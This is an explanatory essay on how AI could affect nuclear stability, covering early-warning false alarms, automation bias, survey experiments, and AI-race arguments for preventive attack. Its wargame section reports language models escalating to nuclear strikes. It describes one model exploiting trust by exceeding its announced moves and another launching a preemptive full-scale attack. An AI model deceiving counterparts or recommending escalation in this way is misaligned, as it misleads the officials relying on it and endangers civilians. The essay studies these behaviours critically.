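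Much of this assumes that an attack has to be perfect. Supporters of damage limitation disagree. They want to reduce the harm of a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before launch or intercepting them in flight, and they see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Winter-Levy notes that American policy has long reflected their view. Most academic specialists side with Waltz and Jervis, who hold that the prospect of losing even two cities is enough to deter an attack.

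Ellsberg's formula suggests when that difference could matter. If a failed strike would be as bad as being attacked first, a strike with a 60 percent chance of complete success has a lower expected loss than waiting only when the chance of being attacked is above 40 percent. If AI raised the chance of success to 90 percent, that threshold would fall to 10 percent.

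## Would AI make early warning safer?

Leaders are more tempted to strike first the more likely an enemy attack seems, and a missile warning system can change their estimate of that likelihood within minutes. A false alarm could therefore start a war even if both sides' weapons are safe. AI might make false alarms rarer and easier to check, but it might also make the remaining ones more convincing.

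### From launch to alarm

Infrared satellites detect the heat from a rocket's engines. Many of them orbit about 36,000 kilometres up, where they stay above the same part of the Earth. An ICBM's engines burn for three to five minutes, long enough for computers on the ground to estimate where the missile came from and roughly where it is going. Once the engines stop, the missile is too cool for most of these satellites to follow. Radars detect the warheads when they rise above the horizon and measure their paths well enough to predict where they will land.

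Officers at a warning centre then compare the reports, check that the sensors are working and look for other explanations, such as a space launch. They want reports from two kinds of sensor because few things cause a false alarm in both. In 1960 echoes from the rising Moon set off an attack alarm at a new American radar in Greenland. A sensor that detects the heat of rockets would not have reported a launch.

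Tactical warning means detecting missiles in flight. Strategic warning means noticing, days or weeks ahead, that an enemy is preparing to attack.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American warning centre in Colorado and at other command posts falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had got into the live system. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and the alarm was over within minutes.

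The Colorado centre also constantly sent test messages to other command posts to show that the lines worked. These messages looked like attack reports, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 a cheap computer chip failed and began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, and the sensors again showed nothing.

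On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the satellite system because it was new. He later said he had never been absolutely sure that the alarm was false. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably triggered it.

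On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. It was a research rocket launched to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch beforehand, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crew. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before the radar showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Specialists disagree about how dangerous this was, since relations were fairly good and Moscow had little reason to expect an attack.

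In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the sensors were right but the warning screens were wrong, so a simple automatic check comparing the screens with the sensor data could have caught the errors. In 1983 and 1995, the sensors had detected something real, and people had to work out what it was.

### When should a leader believe an alarm?

Suppose a warning system detects 99.9 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000. If the daily chance of an attack is one in a million, a million days would include roughly one attack and ten false alarms, so only about 9 percent of alarms would be real. If a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to one in 1,000, a million such days would include roughly 1,000 attacks and still only ten false alarms, so about 99 percent of alarms would be real.

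In general, the chance that an alarm is real is

d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the chance of an attack that day, d is the share of attacks the system detects, and f is the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. The table keeps d at 99.9 percent.

| Chance of attack that day | False alarm 1 day in 1,000 | False alarm 1 day in 100,000 | False alarm 1 day in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
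| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99% | 99.9% |

An alarm is more persuasive in a crisis because leaders already think an attack is likely, not because the equipment works better. That reasoning is sound if their fear is justified. But if they put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 when it is 1 in a million, they will feel 99 percent sure of an alarm that has a 9 percent chance of being right.

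In the earlier example of launch on warning, a leader had to be 95 percent sure of an attack before firing if the country's submarines seemed safe, but only 67 percent sure if they didn't. On a day when the chance of attack is 1 in 10,000, an alarm from the system in the middle column is 91 percent likely to be real, so the leader would fire only if the submarines seemed unsafe.

One false alarm in 100,000 days is about one every 270 years, which is far better than the historical record. The four alarms described above were two for each side in about 15 years, or about one every 2,800 days. At that rate, an alarm would be right only about three times in four even if the daily chance of attack were 1 in 1,000. A crisis may also bring more false alarms, because both sides move their forces and, as Schelling argued, a frightened government acts on thinner evidence.

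A second sensor helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first sensor's. Suppose a radar detects 99 percent of real attacks and wrongly confirms one false satellite alarm in 1,000. In peacetime, a radar detection would raise the chance that the alarm is real from 9 to 99 percent, while an empty radar screen would cut it to about 0.1 percent. In the crisis, the chance of a real attack would still be about even after an empty screen.

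### What AI could improve

Software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to decide. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) lists this among the arguments that AI could make nuclear war less likely. By the timeline given earlier, an alert that arrived two minutes sooner would matter most for a missile from a nearby submarine, giving leaders five minutes to respond instead of three. For an ICBM, they would have 23 minutes instead of 21. But AI can't make warheads rise above a radar's horizon any sooner, so confirmation from a second sensor would take as long as it does now.

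AI could also compensate for human weaknesses. Watch officers spend years looking at screens on which nothing happens, and Horowitz notes that tired or poorly trained people make fatal mistakes. A program could continuously compare every satellite, radar and communications link and detect when one was inconsistent with the rest. It could also learn from old recordings which angles of sunlight and cloud produce false launch warnings, or match an unexpected rocket to a notice that somebody had filed and forgotten. These abilities would have helped in 1983 and 1995.

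An early warning system with fewer false alarms could still make a mistaken launch more likely, because leaders would have good reason to trust its alarms. Suppose AI reduced false alarms from one day in 100,000 to one in a million. If the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 100,000, an alarm from the older system is 50 percent likely to be real, and an alarm from the better system is 91 percent likely to be real. A leader who needed to be 67 percent sure would wait after the older system's alarm but launch after the better one's. Over a million days, the leader would therefore sit through about ten false alarms from the older system, but would start a war over the one expected from the better system. To gain from the better system, a government would have to use it to rule out false alarms without becoming readier to launch.

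### No attacks to learn from

Nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train a warning program partly on simulated ones, which Horowitz thinks makes errors more likely. Missile tests and space launches provide plenty of real data on one or two rockets at a time, but they don't show what sensors would detect if hundreds rose at once while an enemy jammed radars and attacked satellites. A program trained on simulations learns their designers' guesses about how an attack would look, and an enemy might attack differently.

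Testing is just as hard. To show with 95 percent confidence that false alarms occur on fewer than one day in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 days, or 820 years, without a false alarm. Old recordings can't supply that much data, because the United States has had warning satellites for only a little over 50 years. If a system raised no false alarms on 50 years of recordings, that would show only that they occur on fewer than about one day in 6,000.

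An enemy could also try to fool the program by corrupting its training data, breaking into the software or imitating the signals it looks for. An attacker would want to hide a real attack, while a third party might fake one to make two rivals fight. During the Vietnam War, decoys often misled Igloo White, a US programme that scattered automated sensors along North Vietnamese supply routes (Georgia Tech, 2026).

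### Would anyone overrule the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and stop looking for its errors. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people who did a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than people who had no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Horowitz also gives a military example from 2003, when misplaced confidence in the Patriot air defence system's ability to tell friend from foe led to fatal attacks on friendly aircraft.

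Petrov distrusted his equipment partly because it was new. An officer whose AI system had been right for ten years would have much less reason to doubt it, even on the one occasion when it was wrong. Governments might also decide that such a reliable system needed fewer officers, or none, to check its warnings.

Horowitz thinks complete automation is unlikely because armed forces want their equipment to work, test it strictly, and dislike giving up control over their most destructive weapons. They can also train operators to resist automation bias. These are good reasons to doubt that a government would let a computer launch its missiles, but automation bias can also affect decisions that people make themselves. An officer with three minutes to decide and a screen showing a 98 percent probability of attack may have only nominal control over the decision.

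### Looking for signs that an attack is coming

Computers can also distort strategic warning. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began a worldwide search for evidence that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The programme is usually known as RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian for "sudden nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad had to watch for signs such as lights left on at night in government buildings or a sudden demand for blood donors. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, his colleagues reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, even though they didn't believe in them, and Moscow then treated the reports as evidence.

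The KGB also used a computer model. A 1990 review for the American president's intelligence advisory board, declassified in 2015, describes how the model combined some 40,000 military, economic and political factors into one score for Soviet strength, with the United States set at 100. Soviet analysts considered 60 safe and 40 dangerously low, and by 1984 the score had fallen to about 45.

The model measured how weak the Soviet Union was, which is a poor guide to whether the United States meant to attack. Leaders who assumed that a much stronger enemy would strike could see their fear confirmed whatever the United States intended. A modern AI system could read far more intelligence reports, but it would repeat the error if officers had written those reports to please their superiors.

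Strategic warning also affects how leaders interpret tactical warning, because it influences how likely they think an attack is before any alarm sounds. If a program like VRYAN convinced them that the daily chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million, a false alarm from a faulty satellite that they would once have dismissed would seem almost certain to be real. Petrov's alarm came while the VRYAN search was under way. Historians still dispute how close Soviet leaders came that autumn to believing that an attack was imminent.

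### Convincing reports and frightened readers

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode in September (Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises what happened:

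1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and identified the cargo wrongly.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.
4. Aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board the ship.
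5. Officials looked at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

CNN relied on four unnamed people and couldn't establish what the ship was carrying. Still, the case is worrying. As in 1979, people caught the mistake by going back to the original data, but this time they had less reason to check because the report was in a familiar format. Officials who think missiles are on the way also have less time to check than officials preparing to board a ship.

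People can also misread accurate information. In 1988 an American cruiser equipped with Aegis, then the most advanced naval combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members under great stress reported that it was descending towards them.

Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that this kind of human weakness is the main danger. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects that an enemy's mobile launchers are moving, and a worried official sees this as possible preparation for an attack. A better sensor wouldn't reveal whether the move was defensive. AI can also produce such reports faster than anyone can think about them.

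Slovic and Lin support their argument with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a city that would end the war sooner without further American deaths. The strike was supported by 31.6 percent of those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent of those told it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both options together, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1 percent, but total support for using nuclear weapons rose to 40 percent, because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

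The experiment involved no AI, the participants were not national leaders, and Iran could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so the results are weak evidence of how a president would respond to a missile warning. But they suggest that a program could influence a decision through which options it presented together, even if every figure it gave was correct.

### Who is likely to trust AI too much?

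Horowitz expects the danger to change as a technology matures. At first, people tend to think it works better than it does, and he considers this the most dangerous period for AI in nuclear warning. Accidents and disappointments may then make them trust it too little. He compares this to the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. A government that distrusted a good warning program might ignore it when it correctly identified a false alarm. Experience should eventually teach people how far to trust the technology, though Horowitz suggests that a little excess doubt could help protect against automation bias.

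That last stage may take a long time to reach in nuclear warning. People learn how far to trust a weather forecast by checking it against the weather every day. But a warning crew may serve for decades without a serious alarm, and nobody has seen how a warning system performs in a real attack.

Horowitz expects states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear first strike to take the most risks with AI, and he names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan among them. A government that could lose its weapons within minutes may value speed above reliability. Authoritarian leaders may also turn to AI because they often distrust their own officers and might prefer fewer people who could disobey a launch order. Such a leader could see an officer like Petrov, who is a safeguard against false alarms, as a threat.

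However, automation can also reduce the pressure on a government to launch quickly. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the Soviet system Perimeter would pass on launch authority only if its radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors had detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership. A false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds therefore could not have triggered it. Leaders who trusted Perimeter to ensure retaliation also had less need to launch on warning. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

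### What the three powers are doing

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces as racing to add AI to their nuclear command systems. But in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) think nuclear uses are clearly a lower priority for the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The only nuclear use they mention as making progress is protecting nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) against cyberattack.

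But AI can affect nuclear warning without becoming part of the warning system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that AI used in intelligence analysis and decision support could influence how leaders detect threats and interpret warnings. The false report about the Chinese ship came from this kind of work. If AI is spreading fastest through intelligence analysis, it may affect strategic warning well before anyone uses it to interpret signals from missile-warning satellites.

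Much less is publicly known about Russia and China. Russia plans to launch on warning, so it has a strong reason to want faster analysis, but software can't make up for missing sensors. For most of 2015 Russia had no working warning satellites and relied on radar. China's warning satellites are newer than America's or Russia's, so its engineers have fewer years of recordings for training and testing software, and its officers have had less time to learn to recognize false alarms. In November 2024 China agreed with the United States that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that promise doesn't cover the software used to detect an attack.

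## What do experiments show about AI in a nuclear crisis?

Researchers study AI's role in nuclear crises by simulating them. In some experiments, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders or recommend what a leader should do. In others, people respond to a threat that a computer would carry out. Wargames from 2024 found that most of the language models tested tended to escalate, but developers have since replaced those models.

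### Language models as national leaders

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, wanted to know how leading models reason when they face each other in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played six games against each rival and one against a copy of themselves, 21 games in all. The two sides were fictional countries loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads and a weaker army, the other 347 warheads and a stronger army. Each turn had four steps:

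1. Each model assessed the crisis, its opponent's honesty and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced a move and chose its real one, which could be different.
4. Both moves took effect at once. A nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that made it more aggressive, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The table shows how far each model escalated in the 14 times it played, counting both sides when it played itself.

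| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least the level of a tactical nuclear strike | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| At least a nuclear threat against cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full-scale nuclear attack | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of a tactical strike in 95 percent of games. Axios covered the games in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But the 95 percent includes every option from a tactical strike upwards, and two of those are threats to destroy cities, so nuclear weapons may have exploded in fewer than 95 percent of games. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, a summary from Payne's university, reports more cautiously that tactical use was less common than threats.

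GPT-5.2 reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game, the side holding more territory on turn 15, the last turn, would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn and ordered a tactical nuclear strike, writing that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". A safety test without a deadline would have understated how often the model escalates when it faces one.

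### How the models judged their opponents

The models' forecasts were often fairly good. On a scale that runs up to 1,000 points, Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression and Gemini to overestimate it. Gemini's error is more likely to lead to a first strike, because a player that overestimates the chance of being attacked has more reason to attack.

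Claude was good at exploiting trust. At low levels of conflict, it did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. In the range that includes nuclear threats and the first tactical strike, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Its opponents had access to this record but didn't adapt to it.

After nuclear threats or other nuclear moves, the other side de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. None of the models chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. The mildest move any model made was to return its forces to their starting positions.

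### Did the models strike first?

One scenario tested preemptive attack directly. It told each side that the enemy might launch a massive nuclear strike within hours, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that hesitating meant annihilation. The three models responded differently:

- Gemini launched a full-scale attack by turn 4, writing that "the window for preemptive action is closing". This was the only time in the 21 games that a model deliberately chose such an attack.
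- GPT-5.2 issued a final nuclear warning, which a simulated accident turned into a full-scale attack. Its other full-scale attack, in a different scenario, was also an accident, after it had ordered several tactical strikes.
- Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions. It noted that its intelligence had "significant gaps" and that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent. It later escalated and won.

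The prompt made a strong case for attacking under Ellsberg's formula, described earlier, because it made an enemy strike seem likely and the losses from striking first seem small. Gemini accepted these claims, while Claude questioned the intelligence behind them. The scenario therefore tested how readily a model accepts an alarming briefing as much as how aggressive it is. One deliberate attack is also far too little evidence to estimate how often a model would strike first.

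The games offer weaker evidence about preventive attack. In scenarios where one country was overtaking another, the models regularly argued for acting before the balance shifted. But in its notes, Claude attributed the phrase "this opportunity may not come again" to its instructions, so the models may have been following those instructions.

### How the rules shaped the result

The scoring rewarded escalation. The side that made the more aggressive move gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two moves was larger. A lead of five points won the game outright. The models never saw the numerical value of each option, but they could see who was gaining ground. Conceding while the opponent attacked was usually a bad move, which may partly explain why no model ever did so. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unwilling to capitulate, or that they treated any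 concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The game's most important departure from reality is that one side could win with a full-scale attack before the other had a turn to retaliate. Only simultaneous full-scale attacks counted as mutual destruction. Real nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, so the game can't show whether a secure second strike would have restrained the models.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a bitter border dispute. They expected escalation, partly because of Payne's work, but in the first version of their game the two sides avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. A model's behaviour in one game therefore doesn't reliably predict its behaviour in another.

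### Asking for one decision at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's advice depends on the question. It used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which real country the model was advising. Eight models answered every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

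The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of their answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common. The share of answers recommending nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models.

These figures conflict less with Payne's than they seem to. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision independently had a 2 percent chance of being to use nuclear weapons, about 47 percent of games would include nuclear use. Differences in the scoring, the models and the pressure on them could explain the rest of the gap. If a government consulted a model many times during a crisis, the chance that the model would recommend nuclear use at least once would grow in the same way.

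The models' answers also changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, although only the order of the options had changed. Two advisers who asked the same question might therefore get conflicting advice on whether to make a nuclear threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

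Models recommended nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a sample they reviewed, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. When the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike, three of the eight models became clearly more likely to choose a nuclear option. The largest increase was 8 percentage points, for DeepSeek-V3.2.

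The benchmark has no scoring system that rewards aggression, but it is limited in other ways. It doesn't let a model get more information, consult an ally or send a private message. "Use of nuclear force" could mean anything from firing one tactical weapon to trying to disarm the enemy, so the results don't show how often a model would recommend a disarming strike. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

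### Threats that a computer would carry out

Automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons could make a threat to use them more believable. Such a threat is hard to believe when the target can retaliate, because carrying it out could be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A computer programmed to launch could have the same effect, because fear of the consequences would not stop it.

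The same step makes an accident more likely, because an officer who might refuse to launch after a real provocation might also refuse after a false alarm. Suppose sensors wrongly report a provocation on one day in 1,000. The chance of a mistaken launch during a 60-day crisis is then about 0.6 percent if officers catch nine out of ten of these errors, and about 6 percent if nobody can intervene.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three surveys in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read one version of an explicit nuclear threat from Putin. In some versions he would order the launch himself, and in others an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a violation. The first survey had 800 participants. The second,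 of about 1,060 people, and the third, of 117 members of Parliament (MPs), used milder wording that left out a sentence saying a computer would make the final decision.

The table shows the effect of automating the explicit threat.

| | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | higher | no clear change |
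| Support for defying the threat | lower | no clear change | about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | higher | no clear change |

The MPs' answers only partly fit the theory. They thought Russia was about 39 percent likely to carry out the threat whether Putin or a computer was in charge, yet they were less willing to resist the threat when it was a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or thought it would be easier to justify to voters a decision to back down.

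Schwartz and Horowitz say in their August 2026 article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. This simplifies the results, because each effect was missing from one of the three surveys. The scenario also made the threat unusually easy to believe, because British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have trouble proving this, and its rival might suspect a hidden off switch.

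None of the surveys asked whether participants would attack Russia's nuclear forces first. In Ellsberg's terms, fear of an accidental launch would make being attacked seem more likely, and a first strike therefore more tempting. But a system that guaranteed retaliation would also make the consequences of striking first worse. Automation would therefore be most dangerous if a rival thought the system was prone to mistakes and could be disabled.

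### Perimeter

The closest real precedent is Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a Soviet system meant to pass on launch authority after a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory if it had lost contact with the leadership. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction* (2026), someone had to switch the system on first, and authority then went to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision. Former Soviet officials and officers have disagreed since the early 1990s about whether a person had to make that decision. Some said the system could launch missiles by itself, while others said the leadership had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. If an officer did have to decide, retaliation depended on someone who had lost contact with every superior and might have refused. If the system could launch by itself, the main safeguard was that it would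 do so only if it was switched on, detected an apparent nuclear explosion and had lost contact with the leadership.

Perimeter was meant to ensure retaliation after an attack, whereas the imagined system in the Estonia surveys would protect an invasion. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, which would make little sense if it was mainly meant to frighten the United States.

Schwartz and Horowitz say that Russia, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, has made no public commitment to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. But Jensen and colleagues count Russia among seven nuclear-armed states that have promised this "in some form". The disagreement may be about what counts as a promise. The Arms Control Association notes that there is still no agreed definition of keeping a "human in the loop".

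### What would carry over to a real crisis?

No government is known to let a language model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and Payne says nobody is proposing it. A model is more likely to influence a leader by summarising intelligence or drafting options. Both Payne's games and the benchmark suggest that its advice could depend heavily on how a staff officer described the situation. A briefing that mentioned a deadline or a threat to national survival might produce more aggressive advice than one that didn't, even if the facts were the same.

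The exact percentages will soon be out of date. Newer versions have already replaced the three models Payne tested, as he expected. A newer model might be more cautious or more aggressive, so a government would have to test the version it planned to use, with its own instructions and data, and repeat the tests after every update.

It is also unclear whether the models are more reckless than people would be. Schwartz and Horowitz describe wargames in which military officers, officials and academics could exploit a cyber weakness in an enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups that had this advantage launched a nuclear attack. No human teams played Payne's game, so his results can't be compared directly with these.

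None of these experiments gave a model's advice to a person who then had to decide what to do. Jensen and colleagues leave that to future research. Leaders might dismiss a reckless recommendation, or they might trust it too much, as people often do with automated warnings. A better test would put experienced officials through the same crisis, some with a model's advice and some without, give the enemy a credible ability to retaliate, and count how often each group struck first.

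## Could the AI race itself provoke an attack?

A government might launch a preventive attack because it fears what a rival's AI could do in a few years, even if the rival has no plan to strike. War is so destructive that some deal should leave both sides better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that governments may still fail to make one because a state that is about to become much stronger can't credibly promise not to use its new strength. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

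### Why a promise isn't enough

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in all. A war would decide who keeps it and would cost each side 10. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning now, but a 20 percent chance in a year, when its rival's new weapons arrive.

1. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70 − 10 = 60.
2. If it waits, the most its rival can offer is the whole territory for the first year, worth 10. After that, the declining state can expect only what it could get by fighting, which is 20 percent of the remaining 90, minus 10, or 8. Waiting is worth 18.
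3. A permanent split of 65 to 35 would be better for both, since the rising state can expect only 20 from a war now.
4. A year later, though, the rising state could expect 62 from fighting for the rest and only 31.5 from keeping its word. The declining state foresees this and attacks.

Nuclear weapons normally remove this problem. If each side would lose 1,000 in a war, neither gains by fighting over the territory in either year, so the declining state doesn't have to rely on a promise. The problem returns if the declining state thinks its rival's AI will take away its ability to retaliate.

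In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this to a future in which only the United States has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. A penalty that would make a president keep a promise today might seem trivial compared with what overwhelming power could bring. The president who made the promise may also have left office by then, or may want different things once such power is within reach.

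### What the loser would lose

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that AGI matters for world order mainly through its effect on nuclear deterrence. If deterrence survives, the winner of the race won't rule the world, though it would win proxy wars more easily. If the United States lost the race, it might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory. If AGI breaks deterrence, Goldstein and Salib think the danger is grave whoever wins.

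A nuclear state that believed it was losing its deterrent would have options besides attacking. Goldstein and Salib suggest that it might delegate launch authority, build a system that fires unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals, or threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own soil, which no missile defence could prevent.

Fearon himself doubts that AGI will end deterrence. In his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make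 it very hard to invade. By the same reasoning, a country that grew enormously rich through AGI still couldn't safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that merely pursuing a "strategic monopoly", which would upend the nuclear balance, could tempt rivals to attack before it is too late. It distinguishes such a monopoly from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can overpower its rivals in most ways but not disarm them. Earlier sections gave reasons to think AI probably can't disarm Russia or China, but a government that believed it could would still be tempted to attack.

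### The laggard and the leader

The state that is behind in the AI race has the more familiar motive, which is to attack before its deterrent fails. But it would have to attack a stronger rival that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, to prevent a failure that may never happen.

The leader in the AI race might want to attack while its advantage lasts. It could strike the rival's AI industry to keep its monopoly, or the rival's nuclear forces to end the contest. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from researchers at RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that war to preserve a monopoly on AGI and war to prevent one are both unlikely, but that the first is relatively more likely. The laggard has more to fear, but a leader that already had AGI would know more about what the technology could do and might have better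 means of attack.

A laggard that expects to steal the leader's model has less reason to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) report in *Against racing to AGI* that people generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, while keeping out a determined major power takes level five. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, suggests that China might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, copy their work and put it to better use. Attacking American laboratories would then destroy what China hoped to steal. The leader, however, has a reason to use its advantage soon, because theft could cut it short.

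Neither motive makes a nuclear first strike look attractive in normal times. Fearon thinks few leaders would see enough benefit in a premeditated strike to accept the risks. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first, a fear AI could increase by making a first strike look more likely to succeed.

### When would an attack look worthwhile?

RAND's later version of the working paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, sets out four conditions that affect whether a country attacks, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI: the kind of shift in power its leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially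 if they also think the change will be fast and the first country to get there will stay ahead.

To fear disaster, a laggard would have to believe that AI can give someone such an advantage, that the United States is about to get it, and that Americans would use it to destroy another state. Patell and Guest point out that it may doubt any of these claims. If each is 50 percent likely, given the ones before, the chance of disaster is only 12.5 percent (0.5³). The chance rises to 34 percent if each is 70 percent likely, and to 73 percent if each is 90 percent likely.

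The table uses invented numbers to compare expected losses. It assumes that domination and nuclear war would each mean a loss of 100, and that missile strikes on data centres and covert sabotage each have an even chance of ending the threat. Missile strikes carry a 25 percent risk of nuclear war, and sabotage carries a 2 percent risk.

| | Each belief 50% likely | Each 70% likely | Each 90% likely |
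|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 13 | 34 | 73 |
| Missile strikes on data centres | 30 | 38 | 52 |
| Covert sabotage | 8 | 19 | 38 |

Missile strikes are better than waiting only if the laggard thinks each belief is more than about 74 percent likely, but sabotage looks better than waiting in every column. The table overstates the advantage of sabotage, because a ruined training run would probably delay a rival by weeks or months and the saboteur would have to repeat the attack. Ten operations that each carry a 2 percent risk of nuclear war carry a combined risk of 18 percent.

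### Deterrence by sabotage

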